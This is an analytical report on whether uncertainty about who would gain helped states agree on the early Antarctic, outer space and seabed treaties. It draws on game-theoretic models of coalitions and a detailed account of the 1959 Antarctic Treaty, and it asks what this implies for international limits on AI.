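# Did uncertain stakes make early treaties possible? Antarctica, outer space, the seabed and AI

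## The argument that not knowing who will gain makes agreement possible

A pre-emptive agreement limits an activity internationally before anyone does it on a significant scale. The best-known examples date from the Cold War. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserved the continent for peaceful use, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred states from claiming the Moon or putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned nuclear weapons from the deep ocean floor. The United States and the Soviet Union joined all three during an arms race.

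Scholars and officials have often explained this success by the stakes, meaning the money or security a state expects to gain or lose from the rules for a domain or technology. Antarctica, space and the seabed offered little in the near future, and no government could tell which country would profit from them later. The explanation now matters in practice because several proposals call for international limits on artificial intelligence, where the stakes are already large and a few leaders hold most of them.

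### What a treaty can and cannot do

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A government's signature usually signals support for the text, but ratification, the state's formal acceptance, makes the treaty binding. Ratification often needs a vote in the legislature. A state can sign and never ratify, or it can stay out from the start, and many treaties let members withdraw. The political scientist Oran Young notes in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) that the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol that would have extended an agreement on fur seals.

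No authority stands above states to make them join a treaty or to punish them for cheating. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly every attempt at cooperation therefore has two parts. States first bargain over terms, because several possible deals would leave all of them better off than no deal, but they disagree about which is best. They then have to enforce the terms on each other by watching for violations and threatening to retaliate. The argument from uncertainty mainly concerns the bargaining. Any state whose participation matters can hold out for better terms, and it has a reason to do so if it knows which terms it wants.

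### The argument and its three conditions

US President Dwight Eisenhower made this argument in his *Address Before the 15th General Assembly of the United Nations* (1960), where he proposed that states agree to make no sovereignty claims on celestial bodies. He said that countries had not yet developed vested interests in space and so, as Time quoted him, "Barriers to agreement are now lower than they will ever be again."

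The argument is roughly that talks often fail because governments fight over shares. To fight for a larger share, a government must know which terms would give it one. Before anyone has explored a domain or built the machines to exploit it, no government knows this, and no domestic industry or ministry has a stake to defend. Each government therefore judges a proposed rule by how the rule would affect it whether it ended up ahead or behind, and a rule that passes this test for one government will probably pass it for the others. Exploration then reveals who is ahead, which permanently ends the chance to agree under uncertainty. On this view, governments should sign early, even on vague terms, because more opponents will emerge if they wait.

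That reasoning treats three conditions as one. The first is low near-term value, meaning that a state could gain little from a domain within the years its present leaders plan for. The second is level uncertainty, meaning that states do not know how large the total gain or loss will be. The third is distributional uncertainty, meaning that they do not know which states will gain and which will lose. All three may hold at once in an unexplored place, but each helps a treaty in a different way, as a made-up example with two states shows.

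Suppose that states A and B can both reach an uninhabited island that may contain a valuable metal. Without a treaty, each will spend 2 units of money guarding against the other. A treaty that closes the island to both would save them that expense. Suppose also that both know the metal would bring A 1 unit and B nothing within their leaders' planning horizon. By signing, A saves 2 and forgoes 1, while B saves 2 and forgoes nothing. Both sign because they have very little to give up, even though neither is uncertain about anything. If the metal were worth 50 to A, signing would cost A a net 48. B would pay at most the 2 units it saves, so no side payment (a transfer of money, technology or rights that makes a party willing to join) would be large enough to make A sign.

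Under level uncertainty, two states are discussing how to share the metal, but nobody knows whether it is worth 5 or 500. They have less basis for haggling, because neither can work out what a clause is worth or what to demand in return for conceding it. They may well settle for a simple rule and leave the details for later. But if only A owns ships that can do the mining, A can press for 90 per cent without knowing the total. A ban can also still cost a lot when the total is unknown. If 5 and 500 are equally likely, the average is about 250, and a government that reasons by averages will not give that up to save 2.

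Distributional uncertainty can make agreement possible even when everyone knows that the value is high. Suppose the metal is certain to be worth 100, but only one of two states, A and B, will be able to reach it, with even odds. Under a rule of finders keepers, they will contest the site at a cost of 20 each, so each expects half of 100, less 20, which is 30. Under a rule of equal shares, they have nothing to contest and each gets 50, so both prefer to share. (If conflict cost nothing, the two rules would give the same average, and the states would choose sharing only if they disliked risk.) If a survey then shows that A is the state that can reach the metal, A would get 80 under finders keepers and 50 under sharing, so it no longer wants the treaty.

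Low near-term value and uncertainty about who will gain also end at different times. Near-term value stops being low when prices rise or the technology gets cheap, whether or not anyone knows who will gain. That uncertainty can in principle last even after people learn that the stakes are enormous, so it is the more promising basis for agreement on a technology whose stakes are already clear.

### From the veil of ignorance to bargaining between states

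John Rawls made the underlying idea famous in philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not, so none of them can tilt the principles in their own favour. Rawls used this thought experiment to work out which principles are fair, not to describe how people actually bargain.

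The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had described something closer to real life nine years before. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), concerns a person who is helping to choose a group's decision-making rule. This person knows who they are but is "uncertain as to what his own precise role will be" in the long chain of decisions that the group will later make under the rule. They will sometimes be on the winning side and sometimes on the losing one, so self-interest leads them to choose a rule that works well on average. Players do much the same when they settle the rules of a game before they know which rule would favour them in a given round.

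Buchanan and Tullock also listed the conditions for someone to push for a rigged rule. The person would have to foresee which issues will come up, foresee how the generally efficient rule would settle some of them, and dislike those results. They would need another rule that gave them better results, with a gain large enough to outweigh its drawbacks on everything else. The rest of the group would also have to accept that rule. These conditions apply reasonably well to treaties too. A government that expects the issue to be mining, and expects to own the mines, already meets most of them.

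In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan later called this condition the veil of uncertainty. They argued that the veil thickens as a rule becomes more general and permanent. A dairy farmer, for example, can tell at once what a cut in milk price supports would cost and will oppose it. The same farmer might support a lasting rule against political interference in any price, because its effect on one farmer's wealth is much harder to work out.

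An essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) treats this uncertainty as serving much the same purpose as Rawls's veil of ignorance, but cautions that the two "are not interchangeable". As Young (1991) explains in *Political leadership and regime formation*, Rawls stipulates that people do not know their roles in society, whereas the veil of uncertainty arises from actual circumstances that make it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect one's interests over time. The degree of uncertainty can therefore vary, even between parties to the same negotiation.

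In a footnote to *International Regimes* (1980), Young remarked that actors in real situations "will virtually never operate" behind a Rawlsian veil. Ambassadors know which country sent them, how rich it is and how many ships it has. But they may not know how a rule will affect that country in thirty years, and in 1989 Young built a theory of treaty-making on that kind of ignorance.

*Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996), a review of research on international regimes (the rules and procedures that states accept in some area), sets out Young's theory in detail. Standard models of bargaining assume that the parties know who the other players are, what each can do and what each would gain from every outcome. Young thought that real negotiators know far less, and that their ignorance helps them agree. Parties who do not know what the gains will be cannot quarrel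 over dividing them, so they turn from distributive bargaining, the splitting of a fixed sum, towards integrative bargaining, the search for arrangements that leave more for everyone. They are also unsure of their own future positions, and institutions are hard to change once in place, so they have reason to prefer terms that would be acceptable to strong and weak alike. Since everyone generally has to consent, such terms are also the ones with a chance of being adopted. Young relied on two kinds of uncertainty without distinguishing them. In this report's terms, the shift to integrative bargaining depends on level uncertainty, and the preference for fair terms depends on distributional uncertainty.

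Young hypothesised from this that bargaining over a regime can succeed *only* when the issues suit contract-like negotiation and imperfect information keeps a veil of uncertainty in place. If the hypothesis is taken literally, a single successful treaty whose parties all knew how they would fare would refute it. Young did not think a veil was enough, however, and listed other factors that favour success, including effective leadership, an outside shock or crisis, a simple solution that stands out, an option that all parties regard as equitable, and a workable way to check compliance.

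Young and Gail Osherenko then directed a multinational project that tested these hypotheses on six Arctic cases, all about the environment or natural resources. Hasenclever and colleagues report that the evidence went against only two of the hypotheses, each in just one case. This is encouraging but limited support, because five of the six cases ended in a regime and only the talks on Arctic haze did not. Successful talks can show whether states ever agree without a veil, but not whether a veil was equally present in talks that collapsed. If it was, it explains little. Hasenclever and colleagues asked for a better balance of successes and failures in later work.

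### When uncertainty gets in the way

Brennan and Buchanan expected lasting rules to be easier to agree on, because the longer a rule will last, the less sure people are how it will affect them. Fearon modelled cooperation as bargaining followed by a long period of enforcement, and found that a long future helps enforcement but can hinder bargaining. Enforcement is easier because a state that expects to deal with its partners for decades has more to lose from cheating. But each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since the winner will enjoy them for decades, and this can delay agreement for a long time.

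The two views conflict less than they seem to. In Fearon's account, states rank the possible deals differently, so each knows which deal it prefers. When governments cannot rank the deals, the permanence of an agreement gives them no reason to hold out for a particular one. The future is always uncertain, so the question for each historical case is the narrower one of whether the parties could rank the terms in front of them.

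Finus and Pintassilgo's formal analysis, *International environmental agreements under uncertainty*, starts from a result by Na and Shin that the veil of uncertainty can help environmental agreements succeed. Other kinds of uncertainty hinder agreement. Fearon notes that states are often unsure of the least the other side would accept, which leaves room for bluffing. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, models what states can fall back on if cooperation ends. A state that makes a costly policy change under an agreement may weaken its own fallback and therefore its later bargaining power. The model shows that uncertainty about this effect hinders deep cooperation. For instance, a government asked to shut down a research programme might refuse because it cannot tell how quickly it could start again.

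Coastal states gained control over waters out to 200 miles from about the 1970s, and for the next twenty years or more their governments had the authority to stop overfishing, but most did poorly. *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* (2002), which compares Iceland, Norway and Atlantic Canada, puts much of the blame on fights over shares within these countries, and finds that the high uncertainty of the early years made the fights worse. This is roughly the opposite of what Young's argument would lead one to expect. The reason may be that these disputes were between groups within a country that had boats and a political voice. The article allows that uncertainty may work differently where political divisions already exist than where people are founding something new. If so, uncertainty about who will gain helps agreement only where there are few existing divisions, and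 these can form well before anyone has made money in a domain.

Security poses a further difficulty. Hasenclever and colleagues review a hypothesis that states find it especially hard to agree on goods they value relative to what their rivals have. Guns are the standard example, in contrast to butter, and data on East–West conflicts gave the idea some support. Two states that divide butter equally can both eat, but dividing guns equally gives neither an advantage, so their only joint gain is avoiding the cost and danger of an arms race. Realists, whose school of thought puts power first, add that cooperation tends to break down once its unequal effects become apparent.

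### What the cases should show

If the argument is right, states that agreed early on a domain should find it harder to agree on further terms once its value shows. Comparing two negotiations about the same place holds the place constant, but other things change, including the number of states. Eisenhower opened the 1960 address by welcoming newly independent states, which brought the United Nations to almost 100 members, and the membership kept growing. Buchanan and Tullock observed that when everyone must consent, each party can try to take the whole benefit of agreement for itself, so the costs of bargaining may become prohibitive in sizable groups. A later negotiation might fail because of those costs alone.

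If the argument is right, the early treaties should also leave out whatever already had a known value. They should exempt existing uses with identifiable owners, describe them vaguely or not mention them, and their firm prohibitions should cover things that nobody was yet doing.

Buchanan and Tullock conceded that their reasoning fails for a dominant group that knows it is dominant, because on economic motives alone its members "would never rationally choose" rules that gave everyone else an equal part. States should likewise start to resist equal terms once they know that they lead. The most informative evidence would be a government that changed its position after learning about its own prospects. A government that objected from the beginning is weaker evidence, since it may have had other reasons.

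The main rival explanation is that states gave up only what they did not want. On this view, governments signed because they saw no use for, say, a military base on the Moon and so had nothing to lose. Low near-term value would then explain the treaties without any uncertainty about who would gain. Both explanations predict that talks will get harder as value appears and that treaties will exempt what is already valuable, so those two tests cannot decide between them. Better evidence would come from what officials believed when they signed. If they thought the gains might be large, could not tell whether their own country would be the one to make them, and accepted limits anyway, uncertainty about the winner probably mattered. If a government that knew it was ahead signed without complaint because it had no plans for the activity, the rival explanation fits better. A single treaty may contain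 some clauses that fit one explanation and some that fit the other.

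## What models, experiments and earlier comparisons found

Economists have tested the argument mainly on environmental treaties, using games in which each country decides whether to join. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, reasoned that coalitions form more easily among similar countries, and that countries are more alike before research shows which of them pollution will hurt most. They concluded that governments are more likely to form a coalition the sooner they negotiate, and that better scientific information could leave countries worse off overall.

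### How ignorance can enlarge a coalition

In Na and Shin's game, each state first decides whether to join an agreement, and then all states choose how much effort to put into cutting pollution. Members choose the efforts that maximize their coalition's total payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. Cleaner air benefits every state, including those that did nothing for it, so each is tempted to stay out. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

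In an example with three states, the benefit rates are 1, 2 and 3. Each state's payoff is its own rate times the total effort of all three, minus half the square of its own effort. A state acting alone raises its effort until any more would reduce its payoff, which happens when its effort equals its rate. The states therefore contribute 1, 2 and 3, for a total effort of 6 and a combined payoff of 29.

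If all three form a coalition, one unit of effort by any member brings the group a benefit of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so each member contributes 6. Total effort rises to 18 and the total payoff to 54, but the states share this gain very unequally.

| State's benefit rate | Payoff with no coalition | Payoff if all three join | Payoff if it leaves and the other two stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
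| 2 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 36 | 22.5 |
| Total | 29 | 54 | 51 |

In the full coalition, the state with rate 1 gets a benefit of 18 and spends 18 on its own effort, so its net benefit is zero. It will leave, because the other two would still contribute 5 each and its net benefit would rise to 10.5. The remaining pair breaks up too, because the state with rate 2 would get 9.5 in it and 10 if nobody cooperated. The other two possible pairs fail in the same way, so states that know their rates form no coalition and get a total net benefit of 29.

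Now suppose the states know what the rates are but not which state has which. Each expects a rate of 2. In a coalition of three, each contributes 6 and expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. All three join, and the total payoff is again 54, because the rates add up to 6 whichever state has which. This is the simplest form of the case for the veil of uncertainty.

This result is fragile, however, because a state that stayed out would also expect 18. The other two would contribute 4 each and it would contribute 2, so it would expect 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. Finus and Pintassilgo, who extended the game to any number of states, assume that an indifferent state joins, and full membership in the example depends on that assumption. If an indifferent state stayed out, the other two would still form a coalition, and the expected total would be 42. That is well below the 54 expected with full membership, but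 above the 29 that the states get when they know their rates.

The tie disappears if states learn their rates after joining but before choosing their efforts, which Finus and Pintassilgo call partial learning. A state that stayed out would then get 10.5, 18 or 22.5, depending on its rate, for an average of 17. A state that joined would get 18 on average, so all three strictly prefer to join. Partial learning is probably closer to a real pre-emptive agreement than lasting ignorance is, because governments sign first and learn later what they gave up.

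Once they find out, the state with rate 1 gets nothing and could get 10.5 by leaving. It cannot reconsider in the game, but many real treaties allow withdrawal. A veil can therefore explain why a state signed a treaty without explaining why it stays in.

Na and Shin's model also had three states. When the states knew their benefits, either two of them cooperated or none did, depending on how unequal the benefits were. With benefit rates of 4, 5 and 6, for example, which are proportionally closer together than 1, 2 and 3, the two states with the highest rates would form a stable pair.

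### Side payments and larger groups

Side payments can replace the veil in the three-state example. To keep every member in when states know their rates, the coalition must give each at least what it would get by leaving. The last column of the table shows that this takes 51 in total, and 54 is available. If the states split the remaining 3 equally, the state with rate 3 pays 11.5 to the state with rate 1 and 1 to the state with rate 2, or 12.5 in total. Each state is then better off inside the coalition than outside, and not knowing the rates no longer has any advantage.

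Finus and Pintassilgo analysed games with more states. The states' rates run from 1 up to the number of states, so inequality grows with the size of the group.

| Number of states | Coalition when rates are unknown | Coalition when rates are known | Coalition when rates are known, with side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | none | 3 |
| 4 to 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 or more | 3 | 2 | more than 3 on average |

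A bigger coalition does not always produce a higher total payoff. With four to nine states, uninformed states get a higher total than informed ones, even when the informed states can use side payments. This is because outsiders with different rates make different efforts, and uneven effort raises the total cost when each further unit costs more than the last. In the three-state example without a coalition, efforts of 1, 2 and 3 cost 7 in total. If each state instead expects a rate of 2 and contributes 2, the same total effort costs 6.

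With ten or more states, the order reverses, and informed states with side payments do better. A coalition of very unequal members saves a lot by spreading effort evenly among them. Only members enjoy that saving, so they have more to lose by leaving. Diversity therefore helps hold a larger coalition together, although it broke up the one in the first example. This is somewhat encouraging for a government that hopes to lead and is willing to make side payments.

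Even where ignorance helps, it does not help much. A coalition of three is full cooperation when there are only three states, but if ten states share the same expected rate, the payoffs in this game imply that it captures only about 12 per cent of what full cooperation would add. A treaty that nearly every state joins needs some further explanation, such as that it requires very little of its members or that there is a penalty for staying out.

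The effect of uncertainty also depends on what states are uncertain about. Finus and Pintassilgo considered pure level uncertainty, in which all states have the same benefit rate but do not know how high it is. Three states then join whether or not they learn the rate, but knowing it raises their payoffs because they can put in more effort when effort is worth more. When states are unsure which of them will have high costs, three join without that knowledge and two join with it, but knowledge lets the states with low costs do more of the work. This advantage outweighs the loss of a member when there are eight or more states, and with any number if they can use side payments.

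Finus and Pintassilgo conclude that the veil of uncertainty may help when states are less sure how the gains will be divided than how large they will be. This fits the simpler island example, in which one state would be able to reach the metal.

Their game is also a limited guide to treaties on territory or weapons, because it models a good that benefits even countries that don't join. When a growing coalition harms outsiders instead, they have strong incentives to join, and Finus and Pintassilgo note that a coalition of everyone typically forms. An agreement that let its members divide a resource and effectively shut others out might therefore attract members without any veil of uncertainty. The game also assumes that no country's payoff falls because a rival's rises, which would be an odd assumption about an arms race.

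### When nobody knows how large the harm is

Results about level uncertainty change with the details of the model. Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph used a game in which a country effectively either pollutes fully or stops. Each unit of pollution gives the polluter a benefit of 1 and does some amount of harm to every country, including the polluter. Members of a coalition stop polluting only if the harm each unit does to them adds up to at least 1. The stable coalition is the smallest one for which this holds, because if one member left, the others would all start polluting again.

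This implies that greater harm produces a smaller coalition. In an example with ten countries, the harm per unit is either 0.11 or 0.55, with even odds. If the countries learn the figure before deciding whether to join, all ten join when harm is low and two join when it is high. If they never learn it, they act on the average of 0.33, and four join.

On average, the informed countries form a larger treaty, with six members rather than four, but they do worse. Their expected loss, compared with a world in which nobody pollutes, is 18, against 13.8 for the uninformed countries. They cooperate fully when they know the harm is slight but hardly at all when they know it is severe. This result may partly reflect the kind of payoff used in the model, which Finus and Pintassilgo avoided because it pushes countries to all-or-nothing choices.

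Kolstad and Ulph assumed that governments care only about average payoffs. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, added governments that dislike risk. When governments dislike risk only a little, not knowing the harm gives the best overall result in most of the cases they considered. When governments dislike it strongly, it is usually better for countries to wait to decide whether to join until they know the harm. Ulph and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why it took so long to get from the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate to the more substantial Paris agreement.

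Dislike of risk makes a government more willing to accept equal shares when it might turn out to be the loser, but it can also make the same government want more information before it commits to anything. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether waiting is safe, and waiting is not safe in a race that someone may win in the meantime.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, reports an experiment in which groups of ten played for real money. Players could contribute to a common effort to avert a catastrophe that would cost each of them part of their earnings. In one version, they knew that the group had to contribute 150 units in total. In another, they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Barrett and Dannenberg separately varied whether players knew how much the catastrophe would cost them.

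Players cooperated well when they knew the threshold, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold, because each player then had less reason to contribute. If the group needs exactly 150 units and is about to reach that total, a player who holds back one unit causes the catastrophe. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, holding back one unit raises the risk by only about one percentage point. Each player may decide that holding back is worth the added risk, and when they all do, the group falls far short.

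A treaty on a dangerous technology may therefore depend more on whether governments know what would cause a disaster than on whether they know how bad it would be. A ban on a specific act gives them a clear limit, whereas under an agreement to keep a total below some unknown safe level, each party can think that its own small excess will be harmless. The players, however, were individuals in a laboratory, with a small sum at risk and no rivalry outside the game.

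### When states know different things

In Na and Shin's game, all the states are equally uncertain about their stakes. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik studied a trade reform whose winners and losers cannot all be identified in advance, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) report in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* that Fernandez and Rodrik found such uncertainty favours the status quo, even if nobody is averse to risk.

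A made-up vote shows how that can happen. Ten industries vote on a reform, and the majority decides. Four know they would each gain 5. Of the other six, two would each gain 5 and four would each lose 4, but none of the six knows which group it is in. Each therefore expects to lose 1 on average and votes against. The reform fails by six votes to four, although it would benefit six of the ten industries and raise the total income of all ten by 14.

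If all ten had been equally ignorant, each would have expected an average gain of 1.4 and all would have voted in favour. But four already knew they would win, and their certain gains left the other six with worse odds. This uneven ignorance is common among states. A government with a large space programme or several leading AI companies may expect to do well under loose rules. Other governments can see this too, so they have less reason to think their own chances are as good.

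Governments may also disagree about how the world works. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, describes research by Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett, who compared ten models of the world economy and found that coordinating policy using the wrong one could be considerably worse than having no agreement. This problem does not arise in Na and Shin's model, where states hold the same beliefs about what might happen and how likely it is.

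Private knowledge causes a different problem in Urpelainen's model. Each state knows how badly a far-reaching agreement would weaken its own position if cooperation later broke down, but not how badly it would weaken its partner's. If the less vulnerable state is supposed to compensate the more vulnerable one, a state that is not vulnerable has a reason to pretend that it is. Pretending saves it from paying a vulnerable partner and may get it paid by a partner that is not vulnerable.

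Because states can easily misrepresent their positions, giving them a forum to explain those positions does not by itself solve this problem. Urpelainen finds that far-reaching cooperation between a vulnerable and a less vulnerable state can fail even when the joint gains would easily cover the compensation. Sometimes the more vulnerable state even offers the compensation.

Urpelainen illustrates the problem with talks on a joint European fighter aircraft between 1983 and 1985. West Germany wanted an equal partnership with France. The French worried that German industry would learn enough from the project to build fighters alone and compete with France in export markets. They would not accept equality without a substantial side payment, and the two governments never agreed on how to divide the work and the gains. France could not be sure what West Germany would be able to do if the partnership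 broke up, and neither side could remove that uncertainty by promising to behave well.

This weakens the case for side payments in the earlier example, where everyone knew that the state with rate 3 could afford to pay 12.5. If only that state knew its rate, it would have good reason to claim a lower one. Urpelainen suggests that states might prove their vulnerability by doing something that a less vulnerable state would be unwilling to do, or might let an international organisation make the adjustments. The first option requires a suitable signal to exist, and few states would accept the second for their armed forces.

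### Bargaining over terms that last

The coalition games do not model bargaining. Members choose whatever gives the group the highest total payoff, and any side payments follow a formula. Kolstad points out that Na and Shin showed that states are better off if they negotiate before the facts are known, not that they would find it easier to agree. Game theorists usually study the outcomes of negotiations and have no obvious way to measure how hard it is to reach agreement.

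Fearon's point that states hold out harder over lasting terms applies here. In the three-state example with side payments, the state with rate 1 gets 11.5 a year under the agreement and 5.5 without it. If it refuses to sign for a year in the hope of an extra 1 in every later year, it loses 6. If the arrangement runs until a date thirty years away, the extra payments total 29, far more than the loss. If the end date is only five years away, they total 4, and the state should sign at once.

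Barbara Koremenos argues in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that states unsure how an agreement will distribute its gains can limit its duration or plan to renegotiate it, so that they learn how it works before committing for longer. On this account, uncertainty changes the kind of treaty states will sign but need not prevent them from signing one.

However, a short treaty also thins Brennan and Buchanan's veil of uncertainty, because states can foresee five years much better than fifty. An obvious compromise is a treaty with no end date but a review after some years, though a state that expects to be stronger by then may sign only because it intends to ask for more.

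### What happened in actual negotiations

International health agreements are an early counterexample to the idea that ignorance helps countries cooperate. Richard Cooper studied the history of attempts to control the spread of disease across borders and, as Kolstad reports, found that countries cooperated only once they had largely resolved their uncertainty. Before that, they disagreed about how a given measure would affect an epidemic. Cooper concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically when doing so is sure to have costs but its benefits are in doubt.

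The uncertainty in Cooper's history was mostly about whether a measure would work. Governments did not know whether a costly restriction would stop a disease at all, and they had little reason to accept one that might achieve nothing. This is compatible with Young's view that uncertainty about winners and losers helps, but it rules out a general preference for early agreement. Uncertainty about winners and losers can help only if governments already believe that the agreement would bring some benefit.

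The case studies in *Polar Politics* (1993), the book from Young and Osherenko's Arctic project, draw attention to different causes:

- On North Pacific fur seals, states created a regime as a way of settling a conflict over a resource that they were already exploiting.
- On the Svalbard archipelago, north of Norway, the study emphasises the role of stand-in negotiators.
- On polar bears, it stresses the simplicity of the agreement.
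- On the ozone layer, it describes a regime that states built in stages.
- Arctic haze, a form of air pollution, was the one failure.

The fur seal talks fit the image of an untouched domain least well, because hunters and governments already had interests to protect. The parties knew the seals were valuable, so any veil of uncertainty must have covered the future effects of the rules. For Svalbard, Levy, Young and Zurn (1995) recount in *The Study of International Regimes* that the First World War stopped the talks in 1914, and that the regime states created in 1920 was radically different from the prewar proposals. A change in the political setting could explain that outcome whether or not the parties were unsure of their gains.

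Young and Osherenko concluded that several factors together explain success better than any single one. They also found that states could create a regime without a dominant power to impose it, contrary to a leading theory of the time. They thus treated the veil of uncertainty as one cause among several, but did not show how much difference it made. The Arctic haze talks, for example, might have failed for lack of leadership or because the polluters had too much to lose.

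Long negotiations create a further problem, because governments that were very uncertain about their stakes when talks began may be much less uncertain by the time they sign. Levy and colleagues observe that two decades or more often pass between the first efforts and an agreement, as with the fur seal regime. A historian therefore needs to know what each government believed at the end of negotiations as well as at the start.

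There is some evidence that agreements can outlive the conditions that produced them. Levy and colleagues describe a study by Harald Müller of the treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Agencies in the United States and the Soviet Union pursued policies that would breach the treaty, but it gave domestic opponents in both countries an argument against those policies, partly because a breach would damage the state's reputation. In the three-state game, this effect lowers what the state with rate 1 would gain by leaving, though not necessarily enough to keep it in the agreement.

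Six years after proposing that bargaining needs a veil of uncertainty to succeed, Young took a less strict view in the survey he wrote with Levy and Zürn. They said that states sometimes bargain towards an agreement while learning what they have in common, but in other cases strike a deal with a clear sense of what each option would bring them. They advised against putting much effort into searching for conditions that every successful negotiation must meet.

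## Antarctica: the 1959 treaty and the minerals talks of 1981 to 1991

Antarctica is a useful first case because mostly the same states negotiated over it twice. Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, when almost nobody had looked for minerals there. In the 1980s those twelve and a few newcomers negotiated over mining. By then oil prices had risen sharply and companies had asked for permission to prospect, though nobody had found a deposit worth exploiting.

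### What governments wanted in the 1950s

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica between 1908 and 1943: the United Kingdom, New Zealand, France, Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina. Most of the claims are wedges that meet at the South Pole. The British, Chilean and Argentine claims overlap around the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. Chile and Argentina did not recognise each other's claims, but in 1941 they jointly declared that no other country had sovereignty over the peninsula. The other five claimants recognised one another's claims, while most other countries recognised none of the seven.

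The United States had made no claim but had the best grounds for one. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, a history prepared for Congress (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1989), reports that American expeditions had established a basis for claiming 80 per cent of the continent. This area overlapped the claims of all seven countries that had made claims. In 1946 and 1947 the US Navy sent 13 ships and 4,700 servicemen south on a single expedition, which discovered more of Antarctica than all earlier expeditions combined. The Soviet Union also reserved a right to claim territory and insisted on taking part in any political settlement.

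The two superpowers and ten other countries then set up about 50 stations in Antarctica for the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month programme of joint research that began in July 1957. The Americans built one at the South Pole, where six of the claims meet, and the Soviets built theirs in the sector that Australia claimed. The scientists cooperated well, but a country could also use its stations to support a claim to sovereignty or, in the Cold War, as military bases.

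Governments had some interest in resources too. In 1948 the US National Security Council listed peaceful use, freedom of research and free access to develop natural resources among its aims for Antarctica. Whaling was the industry already making money. Norway had sent the first factory ship in the 1905–06 season, after which whalers no longer needed stations on land. It based part of its territorial claim on its whaling captains' early activities.

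### What the 1959 treaty settled

In 1948 the United States proposed that the claimants govern the continent jointly and that it join them by announcing a claim of its own. Only two claimants showed even slight interest. In 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries from the research programme to negotiate a treaty that would reserve Antarctica for science and peaceful purposes. The preliminary talks stalled because Chile and Argentina were reluctant to accept international control and the Soviet Union objected to the existing claims.

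The treaty put the dispute aside, an approach that drew on an earlier proposal by the Chilean jurist Julio Escudero. Under Article IV, a state that signs does not give up or weaken its claim or its grounds for making one. Nothing any state does while the treaty is in force can support an old claim or create a new one. Before this, a government that wanted to maintain its claim had a reason to build huts, occupy them and protest when others did the same. Afterwards a new station brought no legal advantage, so the rivals could stop competing without conceding anything. States that rejected the claims could go on rejecting them. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks any attempt to choose between the two positions would probably have failed to settle the dispute, and the rivalry would have continued.

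The treaty also banned military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. To check compliance, each voting party could send observers to any station at any time and inspect from the air. The treaty had no end date, but after thirty years any voting party could call a conference to review it (Rothwell 1990, *The Antarctic Treaty System*). If that conference adopted amendments and they had not taken effect within two years, any party could withdraw.

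The prediction in the first section was that early treaties would exempt activities that were already valuable, and two exemptions in the Antarctic Treaty fit it. States could still use soldiers, ships and aircraft to support research, as the US Navy was doing. The treaty also exempted the high seas, where whalers by then worked with factory ships, so the parties left the region's one profitable industry alone. The international whaling convention of 1946 weakens this second piece of evidence, because the twelve governments may have seen no reason to write another. They did allow their later meetings to adopt measures on living resources.

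The treaty did not mention minerals. According to the introductory note to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of the treaty handbook, the question came up in the 1959 discussions, but the negotiators thought it "premature" to cover it. Rothwell writes that geologists had found numerous deposits during the research programme but considered them too poor to mine, given the climate and the cost of transport. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that the negotiators also left minerals out because they understood how hard it would be to reach a more comprehensive agreement.

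This second reason does not fit the argument from uncertainty very well. On that argument, minerals should have been easy to settle in 1959, because nobody knew what lay under the ice. But a mining clause would have needed a rule on who issued licences. Claimants would have wanted to license mines in their own sectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union would have refused to recognise those licences. Governments could tell which rule of ownership they preferred without knowing the geology or who would find minerals.

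### Why the United States accepted equal terms

The United States proposed a treaty that gave each of the twelve states the same access and the same vote, even though it had the largest potential claim in Antarctica and its aircraft could reach any point on the continent. Buchanan and Tullock expected such a dominant party to reject equal rules.

One explanation is that Antarctica seemed to hold nothing worth having. This is mostly right economically, since any return from minerals was too distant for anyone in office to plan for. But indifferent governments would not have claimed territory, sent thousands of servicemen or held up talks over international control, and they would hardly have agreed to let rivals inspect their stations. The US list of 1948 also shows that American officials had already thought about resources and wanted to keep access to them.

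Fear of conflict explains the treaty better than uncertainty about who would gain. If the United States had claimed its 80 per cent, it would have quarrelled with seven governments, several of them close allies, and given the Soviet Union a reason to make a claim as well. A treaty on equal terms avoided both problems. The claimants faced a similar choice, because they could not expel either superpower and their legal claims could weaken if they did nothing. As in the first island example, the treaty meant that the rivals did not have to guard against each other, so they would have had reason to sign even if they had known who would gain.

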